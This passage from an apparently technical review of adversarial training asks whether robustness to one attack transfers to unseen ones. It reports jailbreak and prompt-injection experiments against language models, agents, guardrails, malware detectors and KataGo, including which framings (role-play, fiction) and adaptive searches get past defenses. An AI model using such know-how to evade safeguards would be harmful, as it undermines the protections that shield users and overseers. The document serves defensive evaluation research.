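| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 0.22 |

Both scores rise up to size 4. Between sizes 8 and 16, the score on the training attack rises by 6.5 and the mean on unseen attacks falls by 4.7. A developer who tested only on the training attack would therefore choose the classifier that does worse on average on unseen attacks. Kang and colleagues think that the stronger training makes the model fit one kind of distortion and handle the others less well.

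The choice of training attack mattered more than the number of attacks. Training on an attack that limits the overall size of the change, instead of the change to each pixel, raised the mean unseen score to 50.7. Training on both attacks raised it to 50.9 but took twice the computing power. The two attacks are probably too similar for the second to add much, since both alter pixel values directly within a size limit.

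Training without any attacks also produced some resistance to unseen attacks. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered images, raised a standard network's mean unseen score from 13.2 to 23.2. That is still far below 50.7, but it means that a gain on unseen attacks is not by itself evidence that the defender learned something from its training attacks.

Later researchers tested defenses against a wider range of attacks. *Position* (2024), a paper on defending against unanticipated attacks, describes a set of 18 attacks by Kaufmann and colleagues and a score that combines them. It also reports that researchers still understand little about which other attacks a given defense will resist.

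### Changing only the training attacks

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent experiment on language models. They trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would answer them. The attacker's instructions contained no examples of jailbreaks and no advice on writing them. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting a specific and convincing answer and one for keeping to the original request, so an attacker that changed the request into something harmless earned little.

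They then trained the defender, also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 800 successful rewrites and 800 plain harmful requests. After reinforcement learning, they trained it to imitate good refusals and helpful answers to harmless requests. For the control, they repeated the procedure but replaced the attacker's rewrites with attacks from PAIR, an existing automated method.

Both defenders faced five attack families. Besides PAIR and AutoDAN, these were TAP, which searches a branching tree of revisions; PAP, which uses techniques of persuasion; and translation into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The measure is a harmfulness score from StrongREJECT, an evaluation method for jailbreaks:

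$$\mathrm{SR}=(1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}.$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ and $s$ are ratings from 1 to 5 of how convincing and how specific the answer is. The score runs from 0 to 1. The table shows results averaged over two benchmarks of 100 harmful requests each.

| Attack family | Original model | Defender trained on PAIR | Defender trained on CHASE's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
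| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The mean score fell by 43.2% for the CHASE defender and 28.6% for the control. This comparison favors the control, because its average includes PAIR, the attack family it trained on. On the four families that neither defender trained on, the score fell by 50.6% for the CHASE defender and 8.9% for the control. The control's score fell by 0.53 on PAIR and 0.04 on the rest, which gives a transfer ratio of about 0.07. The same ratio is not available for the CHASE defender, because Markasserithodi and colleagues don't report how often the finished defender refused its training rewrites. They report only that it refused 48% of them after the first stage of training, up from none.

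Training against one attack did not always protect against a similar one. PAIR and TAP both revise prompts in response to the defender's answers, yet training on PAIR lowered TAP's score only from 0.54 to 0.48. The content of the attacks may matter more for transfer than the procedure that finds them. According to Markasserithodi and colleagues, their attacker arrived at fictional and role-play framings on its own, and these framings also dominate the published attack methods. They call these framings "latent attack primitives" and say the attacker found them because it was not limited to templates.

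The experiment supports the claim that the difference in results came from the training attacks. It gives much less support to the claim that it came from those attacks being free of templates, because the only alternative tested was PAIR. Training on a mix of attacks from several published methods might have worked as well, and would be a useful comparison to run next.

Some of the transfer may also come from the defender having learned to refuse fictional prompts in general. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous, it complied with 44.4% of 250 prompts overall and with 8% of those set in games or stories. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, but this is a weaker check than harmless fiction because its training had included other Alpaca requests as examples of what to answer.

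The harmfulness score can also fall because the defender becomes worse at answering. Under PAIR attacks on the JailbreakBench requests, the defender refused 11% of the time both before and after training, but its harmfulness score fell from 0.71 to 0.57 because its answers became less convincing or specific. The defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation and reasoning, also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. The improvement against AutoDAN is more clearly a gain in resistance, since refusals rose from 21% to 57% on one benchmark and from 38% to 79% on the other.

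Testing the defender only with old attacks would have made it look much safer. In a standard JailbreakBench test, PAIR prompts developed elsewhere never succeeded against it. When PAIR could revise its prompts against the defender itself, the defender refused only 11% to 15% of the time. The two tests used different judges, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Two more cycles of training, each with an updated attacker, lowered the mean score on the five families from 0.27 to 0.16 and then to 0.12. The score on PAIR also fell, to about 0.25. The gains were smaller each time. Only the defender from the first cycle was tested on harmless requests, so it is unclear how the later cycles affected its handling of them.

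### Swapped words and inserted sentences

In 2024, HarmBench's developers trained a language model called R2D2 on strings found by GCG, which made it more robust to that method. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) object in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that GCG is only one of many ways to replace pieces of text. HarmBench's developers did not test R2D2 against searches that find replacements differently, such as those that use another language model to suggest words that fit.

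Tamber and colleagues ran tests of this kind on models that score text instead of writing it. The models were retrievers and rerankers, which find and order passages for search engines, and reward models, which rate answers during the training of assistants. Success is easy to define for these models without a separate judge. An edit succeeds if it makes an irrelevant passage rank first or a worse answer outscore a better one. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good text succeeds if it raises the score.

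They trained separate copies of each model on different attacks. One attack makes simple edits, such as deleting a word or swapping two characters. Another, HotFlip, uses the model's gradients to choose replacements, much as GCG does. A third inserts unrelated text. For the edit attack, the table gives the average number of steps an attacker needed, so a larger number means a more robust model. Failed attacks are counted as 512 steps.

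| Model | Training attacks | Steps needed, simple edits | Steps needed, HotFlip | Inserted sentences that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | None | 122 | 62 | 21.1% |
| Reranker | Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 23.0% |
| Reranker | HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 21.8% |
| Reranker | Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 0.2% |
| Reward model | None | 98 | 94 | 2.3% |
| Reward model | Simple edits | 256 | 176 | 1.8% |
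| Reward model | HotFlip | 226 | 258 | 2.0% |
| Reward model | Inserted text | 163 | 142 | 0.03% |

In both models, training on one kind of edit helped against the other. This makes sense because both attacks gradually corrupt a text until its score rises. Training on either kind of edit didn't help the reranker against inserted sentences, and training on inserted text made it slightly more vulnerable to both kinds of edit.

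The reward model behaved differently from the reranker. Training on inserted text raised the number of steps an attacker needed by 66% for simple edits and by about half for HotFlip. The model gained less from a common method that perturbs its internal representation of each word. Tamber and colleagues do not explain why the reward model differed. It was larger than the reranker, started from a different language model and learned from different data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

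A developer who knows about both threats can train on both. Tamber and colleagues combined the three kinds of attack with the internal perturbations. For the reward model, this raised the steps needed to 276 for simple edits and 272 for HotFlip, while keeping inserted sentences at 0.03%. Since those attacks are no longer unseen, the only fair test of transfer left in their suite is an attack that uses replacements suggested by another language model, which none of the training methods included. Against that attack, the combined training raised the average from 49 steps to 83, but the attack still succeeded 97% of the time within the limit.

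The search could try 256 edited versions at each step, so this is a demanding test. The result suggests that training on a mixture of known attacks gives some protection against a new attack of a similar kind, but that most of this protection disappears if the attacker can keep searching.

### New strategies and new capabilities

An unseen attack may combine familiar actions in a new way, or it may use an action that was unavailable during training. Experiments on malware detectors separate these cases unusually well. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who hide malicious Android apps by adding harmless code from other apps. The malware still works, but the detector may classify it as safe.

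McFadden and colleagues used two attackers that choose from the same set of code fragments. APG, an older method, takes one app at a time and greedily adds the fragments that most affect the detector's decision. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning to develop a general policy for choosing the next fragment. The researchers trained seven types of detector for 15 rounds against each attacker, repeating the experiment with ten random seeds and two training periods. In each round, they collected apps that fooled the current detector and added them to its training data.

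| Detector trained against | ASR of REPLICANT | ASR of APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Detectors trained against REPLICANT resisted both REPLICANT and APG. On average, they resisted APG better than detectors trained against APG itself. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of altered apps the detectors saw in training. APG always makes the same choices in the same situation, so it produces a narrow range of altered apps. REPLICANT explores at random while it learns, and the training program keeps every successful app from that exploration.

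This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety. REPLICANT was also the stronger attacker, and McFadden and colleagues gave it more training in later rounds so that it would keep finding successful apps. The detectors trained against it may therefore have had more and harder examples.

In a further experiment, they removed half of the code fragments before training. They tested the resulting detectors against a REPLICANT attacker that had only the remaining half, then gave the attacker the removed fragments in stages. The last row below comes from the earlier experiment.

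| Fragments used to train the detector | Fragments available to the attacker | ASR of REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| Half | The same half | 8.7% |
| Half | All | 91.3% |
| All | All | 9.9% |

In the last row, detectors trained on all the fragments stopped an attacker that could use all of them about 90% of the time, so the attacker is not simply too strong to stop. Resistance learned from one half of the fragments failed to carry over to attacks that could use the other half. The transfer ratio is roughly 0.09 if an untrained detector would have lost almost every time in both conditions. That assumption is reasonable, since a saved REPLICANT attacker beat untrained detectors 99.9% of the time in a related test.

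For the email assistant described at the beginning, the equivalent would be an attacker who could plant text only in message bodies during training but can later plant it in calendar entries or a new tool's output. Malware detectors differ greatly from language models, so the 91.3% figure can't be used to predict the result in such a case. But a developer who adds a tool should treat the earlier robustness figures as out of date until someone has tested attacks through that tool.

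An attacker can also defeat a defense without any new capability. In Go, the rules fix which moves are legal, so an attacker can only combine familiar moves in new ways. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) studies KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. An earlier team had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games. The adversary plays Go badly, but it exploits KataGo's inability to judge when a ring-shaped group of stones is in danger.

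KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The updated program no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary against it, using 6% of the computing power that had gone into training the program. The new adversary won 91% of games with an unrelated trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

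They also tried nine rounds of alternating training, in which a new adversary attacked each new version of the defender. The final defender won most games against every earlier adversary, but another new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games against it, again using a ring. To a human player, the ring attacks differ only subtly and a single defense works against all of them. The defender had evidently learned to handle particular rings without learning that general defense.

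This result complicates the lesson from CHASE that shared strategies help robustness to transfer. People may put two attacks in the same family because they see what the attacks have in common, but robustness can only transfer through those shared features if the defender has learned to recognise them. The family names alone don't show whether it has.

The training did make KataGo harder to exploit. The adversary that won 81% of games when the defender could examine 512 positions before each move won only 4% when the defender could examine 4,096. The original adversary had beaten the undefended program almost every time at 4,096 positions. Another adversary, trained for longer, still won 42% of games when the final defender could examine 65,536 positions.

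### What an average can conceal

All of these experiments report transfer as an average over attack families or models, and in several of them the average hides a case with no gain. Kang and colleagues' best single-attack training substantially improved scores on every unseen attack except fog. Fog accounts for a sixth of their mean, so a classifier could score well overall and still fail on fog.

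In CHASE, translation is the exception, because training made the defender worse against this attack. On the JailbreakBench requests, the original model refused 92% of translated requests and the trained defender refused 77%. The harmfulness score rose from 0.04 to 0.12. Markasserithodi and colleagues fairly point out that answers with such a score contain little useful content, but the score was still 0.10 after two further cycles.

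The malware results vary in the same way across detectors. APG succeeded 16.3% of the time on average against detectors trained on REPLICANT, but 51.2% of the time against one type, a neural network called HCC. Training HCC directly against APG worked slightly better than training it on REPLICANT.

Attackers can keep using any attack family that still works, so a report on whether gains transfer should give the gain for each family and identify the family with the smallest gain. Developers should also retest that family, because its result may be low partly by chance.

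The way the average is calculated can matter too. CHASE's 43.2% reduction is the drop in the mean score after training. Averaging the ten percentage changes instead, one for each combination of family and benchmark, gives a reduction of only 20%. The difference comes almost entirely from translated JailbreakBench requests, where a rise from 0.040 to 0.115 counts as a 187.5% increase. Comparing mean scores is more sensible here because it doesn't inflate changes to an attack that rarely worked.

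The transfer ratio has the same weakness when its denominator, $G(S)$, is small. In the text-scoring study, training the reward model on inserted text lowered the ASR of inserted sentences from 2.33% to 0.03%, a gain of 2.3 points. The ASR of simple edits, which were unseen, fell from 93.3% to 85.0%, a gain of 8.3 points. Training therefore removed 99% of successful insertions and 9% of successful edits, and the ratio of these relative reductions is 0.09. The transfer ratio is 3.6 because it divides the gains in points, which makes the training look more effective against unseen attacks than against the attack it used.

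Both ratios are valid. Differences in points describe how many more attacks fail, and relative reductions describe how much of each weakness is gone. A developer should choose one before seeing the results, because when the denominator is small, the choice can determine whether transfer looks excellent or poor.

The denominator can be zero even when the defender has improved. HotFlip attacks succeeded against Tamber and colleagues' retriever 100% of the time both before and after it was trained on them, so the gain in attack success rate was zero and the ratio is undefined. But the average number of steps needed rose from 16.2 to 18.4. The success rate didn't reflect this change because the attackers had so many attempts.

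Random error makes small denominators worse. If the errors in the two gains are independent and small compared with $G(S)$, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(T)\approx\frac{1}{|G(S)|}\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_U^2+T^2\,\mathrm{SE}_S^2},$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_U$ and $\mathrm{SE}_S$ are the standard errors of the gains on unseen and training attacks. Suppose both are 3 points. With gains of 10 points on unseen attacks and 40 on training attacks, the ratio is 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.08. With gains of 1 and 4 points, the ratio is still 0.25, but the formula gives a standard error of about 0.8 and is itself no longer reliable. The data would then be consistent with full transfer, none at all, or harm.

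A defender can raise its ratio by learning less from its training attacks, which shrinks the denominator. In Kang and colleagues' results, the lightest training has a ratio of 0.43 and training at size 8 has 0.37, yet the second classifier scores 11.5 points higher on unseen attacks. The gain on unseen attacks is therefore the better measure for choosing between defenders. The ratio is more useful for diagnosis, since a low value means that more training on the same attacks is unlikely to help and that the training set needs attacks of another kind.

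## Tests with attackers from other checkpoints and with new attackers

A held-out attack set keeps the attacks fixed while the defender changes. Developers who train an attacker alongside the defender can also use the attacker for testing. They save copies of both models at several points in training (checkpoints) and run every saved attacker against every saved defender. The resulting table of attack success rates is called a *cross-play matrix*.

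### Reading a cross-play matrix

In the two invented examples below, attacker 1 and defender 1 come from the start of training, and attacker 3 and defender 3 from the end. Each entry is an ASR in percent. Bold entries pair an attacker and defender from the same point in training.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | **40** | 20 | 12 |
| Attacker 2 | 62 | **38** | 25 |
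| Attacker 3 | 75 | 58 | **40** |

The training curve is the diagonal of the table, because the log records only how the current attacker does against the current defender. The curve is nearly flat, at 40%, 38% and 40%, even though the defender improved. Each row follows one attacker across the three defenders, and success rates fall steeply in every row, from 40% to 12% for attacker 1 and from 75% to 40% for attacker 3. The diagonal stayed flat because the attackers improved about as fast as the defender did. In the column for defender 1, successive attackers succeed 40%, 62% and 75% of the time.

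A much better-looking curve can come from a much worse run:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | **60** | 55 | 50 |
| Attacker 2 | 33 | **30** | 27 |
| Attacker 3 | 13 | 12 | **10** |

The success rate of attackers against defenders from the same checkpoint (the diagonal) falls from 60% to 10%, but attacker 1 still succeeds half the time against the final defender. Most of the fall comes from the attackers getting weaker during training, as their success rate against defender 1 drops from 60% to 13%. This may happen when an attacker shares weights with the defender.

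A developer can divide the 50-point fall between the two models by changing one at a time. Replacing defender 1 with defender 3 while keeping attacker 1 lowers the ASR by 10 points, from 60% to 50%. With attacker 3, the same replacement lowers it by only 3 points, from 13% to 10%. The defender's share is 3 or 10 points, depending on which model is changed first. In the first matrix, the defender's share is 28 or 35 points, and the attackers' improvement cancels it exactly.

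A developer can fill in the matrix by letting each attacker write new attacks for each defender, or by replaying attacks it has already written. Replaying takes less work, but it can make the entries off the diagonal too low. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured this with language models that attack other language models over several rounds and learn from the responses. They replayed the input sequence from each of 62 successful attacks three times against each of three models. The attacks succeeded in 67% of trials on the model they were written for and 12% on the other two.

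With replayed attacks, the values in a row could therefore fall to the right of the diagonal even if the later defender were just as weak in other ways. The entries to the left of the diagonal help distinguish this from real improvement. If the defender has improved, attacks written for defender 2 should work at least as well on defender 1. If they also fail on defender 1, they were probably tailored to defender 2.

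### Matrices from real training runs

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a full matrix for its method, ARLAS. The defender is an agent that carries out tasks on simulated web pages and holds invented personal data, such as a password. At each step the attacker adds a message to the page. The attacker earns a point if the agent leaks any of the data and loses one otherwise. The agent earns a point for finishing the task and loses one for leaking or failing. Wang and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, although both sides lose a point if the agent fails the task without leaking data.

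The attacker and the agent both start from Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They first learn to imitate successful runs by a larger model, then train for 15 iterations of reinforcement learning (RL). The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent leaks data on tasks not used in training, averaged over three runs.

| Attacker | Original agent | After imitation | RL, 5 iterations | RL, 10 iterations | RL, 15 iterations |
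|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **2** | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| After imitation | 16 | **22** | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| RL, 5 iterations | 29 | 30 | **24** | 19 | 19 |
| RL, 10 iterations | 44 | 45 | 41 | **31** | 25 |
| RL, 15 iterations | 55 | 53 | 45 | 42 | **37** |

Once reinforcement learning begins, no attacker's success rate rises. The final attacker's rate falls from 53% to 37%, and that of the attacker from iteration 10 falls from 45% to 25%. The diagonal rises from 2% to 37%, so someone who saw only those pairings would wrongly conclude that the agent had become far easier to attack. The imitation stage made the agent slightly more vulnerable to the weaker attackers, perhaps because learning to fill in forms also made it able to enter its owner's password.

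In ARLAS the agent trains against all earlier attackers as well as the current one, so its training log would not follow the diagonal. Averaging each column over the attackers available at that stage gives a rough estimate of the logged values. Starting from the imitation stage, the averages are 22%, 20%, 21% and 23%. They barely change, although the agent has improved against every attacker in the table.

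The method worked less well on Qwen3 14B, which leaked little to begin with. The first four attackers' success rates were each one percentage point lower against the final agent than against the original, while the final attacker's rate rose from 12% to 17%. Wang and colleagues write that both the attacker and the agent improved. Their matrix supports this for the attacker but contains no clear evidence that the agent became more secure.

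Wallace and colleagues made a similar comparison in their self-play experiments. Later attacker checkpoints were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every defender checkpoint. The dips in their training curve are therefore unlikely to come from a weakening attacker, which strengthens the case that the defender caused them. They draw no conclusion about the defender itself from the matrix.

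A separate test replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT-5 models up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier models as on later ones. Because the attacks were held constant, these results fill only one row of a matrix of attackers against models.

The third example, *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), trains a guardrail, a classifier that screens prompts before they reach an assistant. The attacker is a language model with fixed weights that applies and combines jailbreak strategies from a collection. It gets stronger by adding strategies that work in a separate trial, and it keeps the old ones, so it is less likely to weaken than an attacker whose weights are being retrained.

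Qi and colleagues saved an attacker and a guardrail each time the collection grew by 25 strategies, from 50 to 200. They ran each of the seven attackers against each of the seven guardrails, with up to 60 queries per harmful request. The results resemble the first invented matrix in that later attackers do better against early guardrails, and later guardrails resist early attackers better. For example, the attacker saved at 150 strategies gets past the guardrail saved at 50 on 84% of requests.

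A second test suggests that the guardrail also became better at stopping unfamiliar attacks. Qi and colleagues wrote one fixed set of attacks from families they had excluded from training. These attacks got past the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage 54% of the time and the one from the 200-strategy stage 26% of the time. When the attacker's collection stayed at 50 strategies throughout training, they got past the final guardrail 49% of the time. Nobody adapted these test attacks to the guardrail, so attacks tuned to it would probably succeed more often.

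### Cycles, and why one rating can hide them

A defender that trains only against the latest attacker may lose its resistance to earlier ones, and training can then cycle as in rock–paper–scissors. The invented matrix below has three attack strategies and three defenders, with each defender most recently trained against a different strategy.

| | Defender trained on A | Defender trained on C | Defender trained on B |
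|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| Strategy B | 35 | 60 | 10 |
| Strategy C | 60 | 10 | 35 |

Once the defender has learned to resist A, the attacker does best by switching to C. When the defender learns to resist C, the attacker moves to B and then back to A, which again works 60% of the time. In the log, every new strategy starts at a 60% success rate and falls to 10%, so each stretch of training looks like a success. The matrix shows that the defender has forgotten how to resist A, because the success rate in A's row rises from 10% back to 60%.

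Suppose the developer summarises each defender with a single rating, such as its average ASR. All three defenders score 35%, which conceals the fact that each has a different serious weakness. A more elaborate rating system has the same limitation. Chess ratings, for instance, predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. Applied to attacks, with $r_a$ as the attacker's rating and $r_d$ as the defender's, such a system assumes that

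$$\log\frac{p_{ad}}{1-p_{ad}}=r_a-r_d,$$

where $p_{ad}$ is the probability that attacker $a$ succeeds against defender $d$. If one defender is better than another against any attacker, it must then be better against all of them. No choice of ratings can reproduce the cycle.

The formula also provides a check. Write $o_{ad}=p_{ad}/(1-p_{ad})$ for the odds of success. For any two attackers and any two defenders, the ratings cancel out and

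$$\frac{o_{11}\,o_{22}}{o_{12}\,o_{21}}=1.$$

For strategies A and C against the first two defenders in the cycle, the ratio is about 0.015, so a rating would be badly misleading. In the Gemma matrix, the ratio for the models after imitation and after 15 RL iterations is about 1.2, close enough to 1 for a rating to be a reasonable summary of those four entries. An average also depends on the mix of attackers. If a developer saves ten near-identical attackers that all use strategy A, the defender trained on A will have the best average.

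Ratings can hide weaknesses even when the results contain no cycle. In the benchmark from Jain and colleagues, attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (7.9%) and GPT-5.4 (9.5%). But in a follow-up with more attempts, attackers got Opus to reveal a session password 50% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a scenario where the attacker forges a reviewer's approval of a paper, attacks succeeded 43% of the time against Gemini and never against Opus.

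To prevent forgetting, Wang and colleagues train the agent against a population of attackers. In each training episode, the agent faces an opponent drawn with equal probability from all the attacker checkpoints so far. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, which encourages it to look for new weaknesses rather than repeat attacks that work only on outdated versions. The drawback is that the agent faces the newest attacker in a smaller share of episodes as the population grows. With 15 attackers, the newest appears in only one episode in 15.

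Wang and colleagues also trained a version without the population, in which the latest agent always trained against the latest attacker. The table compares how the two final agents performed against three final attackers. SPAG, which Wang and colleagues adapted to web tasks, is an earlier method for training language models through adversarial games.

| Final attacker | Agent trained without population | Agent trained with population |
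|---|---|---|
| From SPAG | 6% | 6% |
| From the version without a population | 10% | 6% |
| From the version with a population | 41% | 34% |

The agent trained with a population does at least as well in every row. But someone who compared only the agents' results against their own attackers (10% and 34%) would choose the less robust agent.

The comparison supports population training, but it doesn't prove that forgetting was the problem. Proving that would require testing the other version's checkpoints against attackers from its own other checkpoints, to see whether early attackers became effective again. The gain was small outside the training environment. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injections against agents that use tools, the original Gemma model had an ASR of 6.3%, the population-trained agent 5.4% and the other agent 6.6%.

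### Training a new attacker against the finished defender

Every attacker in a cross-play matrix was trained against defenders that existed at the time. The finished defender may have weaknesses that none of them had, and the old attackers weren't trained to find those. Tests with old attackers can therefore show that the defender still resists earlier attacks, but finding its new weaknesses takes an attacker that can adapt to the finished model.

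1. Freeze the finished defender, together with its system instructions and tools.
2. Choose a fresh attacker that took no part in the defender's training.
3. State the attacker's budget and what it can see, then train it against the defender or let it search for attacks.
4. Run the best attacks again, so that lucky successes don't inflate the ASR.
5. Do the same against the baseline, which is usually the defender before adversarial training, starting from the same attacker with the same budget.
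6. Repeat both searches several times and plot ASR against budget for the two defenders.

The baseline needs its own attack search because an attacker adapts to the agent it trains against. In the Qwen matrix, the final attacker did better against the final agent than against the original one, but it had trained only against the latest version of the agent. Training a new attacker against each agent might reveal a gain in robustness that the matrix shows as a loss.

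The plot is more informative than one pair of success rates. The vertical distance between the curves is the gain at a given budget. The horizontal distance is the extra effort an attacker needs to reach the same success rate. This distance can remain large even when both defenders eventually fail almost every time.

Game theory has a name for what this test tries to measure. A player's *exploitability* is how much an opponent can gain by finding the best reply to that player's strategy, compared with the result when both play as well as possible. Let $s(\theta,a)$ be the ASR of attacker strategy $a$ against a defender with parameters $\theta$, averaged over tasks. Then

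$$\mathrm{Expl}(\theta)=\max_a s(\theta,a)-v,\qquad v=\min_{\theta'}\max_a s(\theta',a).$$

Here $v$ is the ASR that the best attacker would achieve against the best possible defender. Nobody knows $v$ for a language model, but it is the same for the baseline and the finished defender, so subtracting one exploitability from the other cancels $v$ and leaves the difference between the two maxima.

A search gives only a lower bound on each maximum, because it may miss the best strategy. If it finds nothing, the bound is zero, which is true of every defender. The defender may be very robust, or the search may have been too weak. Running the same search on the baseline helps to distinguish these possibilities. If it breaks the baseline easily, the search at least works there, but it may still miss a strategy that would break the trained model.

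A curve can level off before the search has reached the maximum. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A developer who had used only GPT-5.5 could have concluded that the agent was more robust than it was.

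### What new attackers have found

Nasr and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defenses they tested. They chose from four methods: gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defense, they used the methods that seemed most likely to work.

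Three of the 12 defenses are models trained on attacks. Reinforcement learning broke two of them, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, in every case tested. The attack success rate against the third, MetaSecAlign, rose from a reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% under the search.

The training may have helped despite the 96% rate, because the same search might succeed even more often against a model without that training. Nasr and colleagues ran the search on both MetaSecAlign and Llama-3.3 70B, the model it is based on, so their results allow a direct comparison.

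| Measure | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of one standard fixed attack | 35% | 5% |
| ASR of the search, up to 800 queries | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries to the first success | 14 | 37 |

Training removed about six-sevenths of the fixed attack's successes. It lowered the search's success rate by 4 percentage points and raised the median number of queries an attacker needed by a factor of between two and three. The training made the model harder to attack, but anyone with an afternoon and a modest budget could overcome the added difficulty. The median excludes cases in which the search failed, so it slightly understates the effort needed against MetaSecAlign.

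Knowing how a defense works can help an attacker. One of the 12 defenses, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different request and flags any action that appears in both runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with that information.

Automated search missed attacks that people found. On 29 combinations of model, defense and task that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the human contestants collectively succeeded in all. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, evidently because of the limits of the method rather than those of the defenses.

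However, the contest favored the human contestants. Up to several hundred people worked on each combination and one success by anyone was enough, whereas the search had a single run. Nasr and colleagues think restarts would help the search considerably, because its results vary a lot from run to run. Three contestants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

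MetaSecAlign and the other two trained defenses were trained on attacks prepared in advance or generated by set procedures. Nasr and colleagues expect better results when the attacks are optimised during training, so their findings may not apply to defenders co-trained with an attacker. Qi and colleagues tested four such defenders released by other researchers. Within 60 queries per request, the DARWIN attacker broke two of them on every request and the other two on 97% and 92% of requests. The average number of queries ranged from about 3 to 21. Qi and colleagues report no matching results for the models before co-training, so these figures show that the defenders are still easy to break but not whether co-training helped.

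Jain and colleagues examined the effect of the budget more closely in a benchmark that appeared at ICML 2026. It has 21 scenarios, each with an automatic check for whether the attack succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, for 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see what had happened in earlier ones, while the defender started each round with no memory of previous rounds.

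| Defender | Attacks successful in round 1 | Attacks successful by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A single-round test would have made all three look nearly unbreakable. The success rates were still rising at round 15, the limit Jain and colleagues set to save computing power. Their conference abstract gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

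More attempts raise the chance that one will succeed, but the attackers were also learning from their earlier attempts. On three scenarios, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the responses, and in none when they could not. A stated budget should therefore include what the attacker can learn from each query, as well as the number of queries.

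The choice of attacker also mattered. The three attackers together found between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker. They also had three times as many contests, which explains some of the difference.

The main results compare finished models and don't measure a gain from training. However, Jain and colleagues report one before-and-after test, in which they added a paragraph to the defender's instructions telling it to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. They ran the attacker afresh against both versions, and its success rate on six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. Successes fell from 13 in 45 to none in the forged-approval scenario but stayed at 18 in 45 in the password scenario. The same design would work for adversarial training, with the untrained and trained models in place of the two sets of instructions.

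A small test of a different kind of defense had a more encouraging result. Progent leaves the model unchanged and adds a program that checks every action against a list of permissions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On average over three runs, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written specifically to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

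The lower figure cannot be the best an adaptive attacker could do, because such an attacker could always fall back on the ordinary attacks, which succeeded 4.2% of the time. The result shows only that one attempt at adapting failed. Narisetty and colleagues say much the same, since they used a weak model and a single hand-written template, and they leave stronger, automatically optimised attacks for later. Still, there is good reason to expect this sort of defense to be harder to break, because even if an attacker persuades the model, a separate program that doesn't read the attacker's text as instructions can block the action.

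### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

Fixed attacks are better for comparing versions of a model. A developer can run exactly the same texts on this year's model and last year's at little cost, and other people can repeat the test. But fixed attacks become less informative over time, as sealed test sets do. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the standard attack in AgentDojo never worked on GPT-5 Mini, whereas their search succeeded 75% of the time. The standard attack would also succeed 0% of the time on a successor to that model, whether the successor was far more robust or no more robust.

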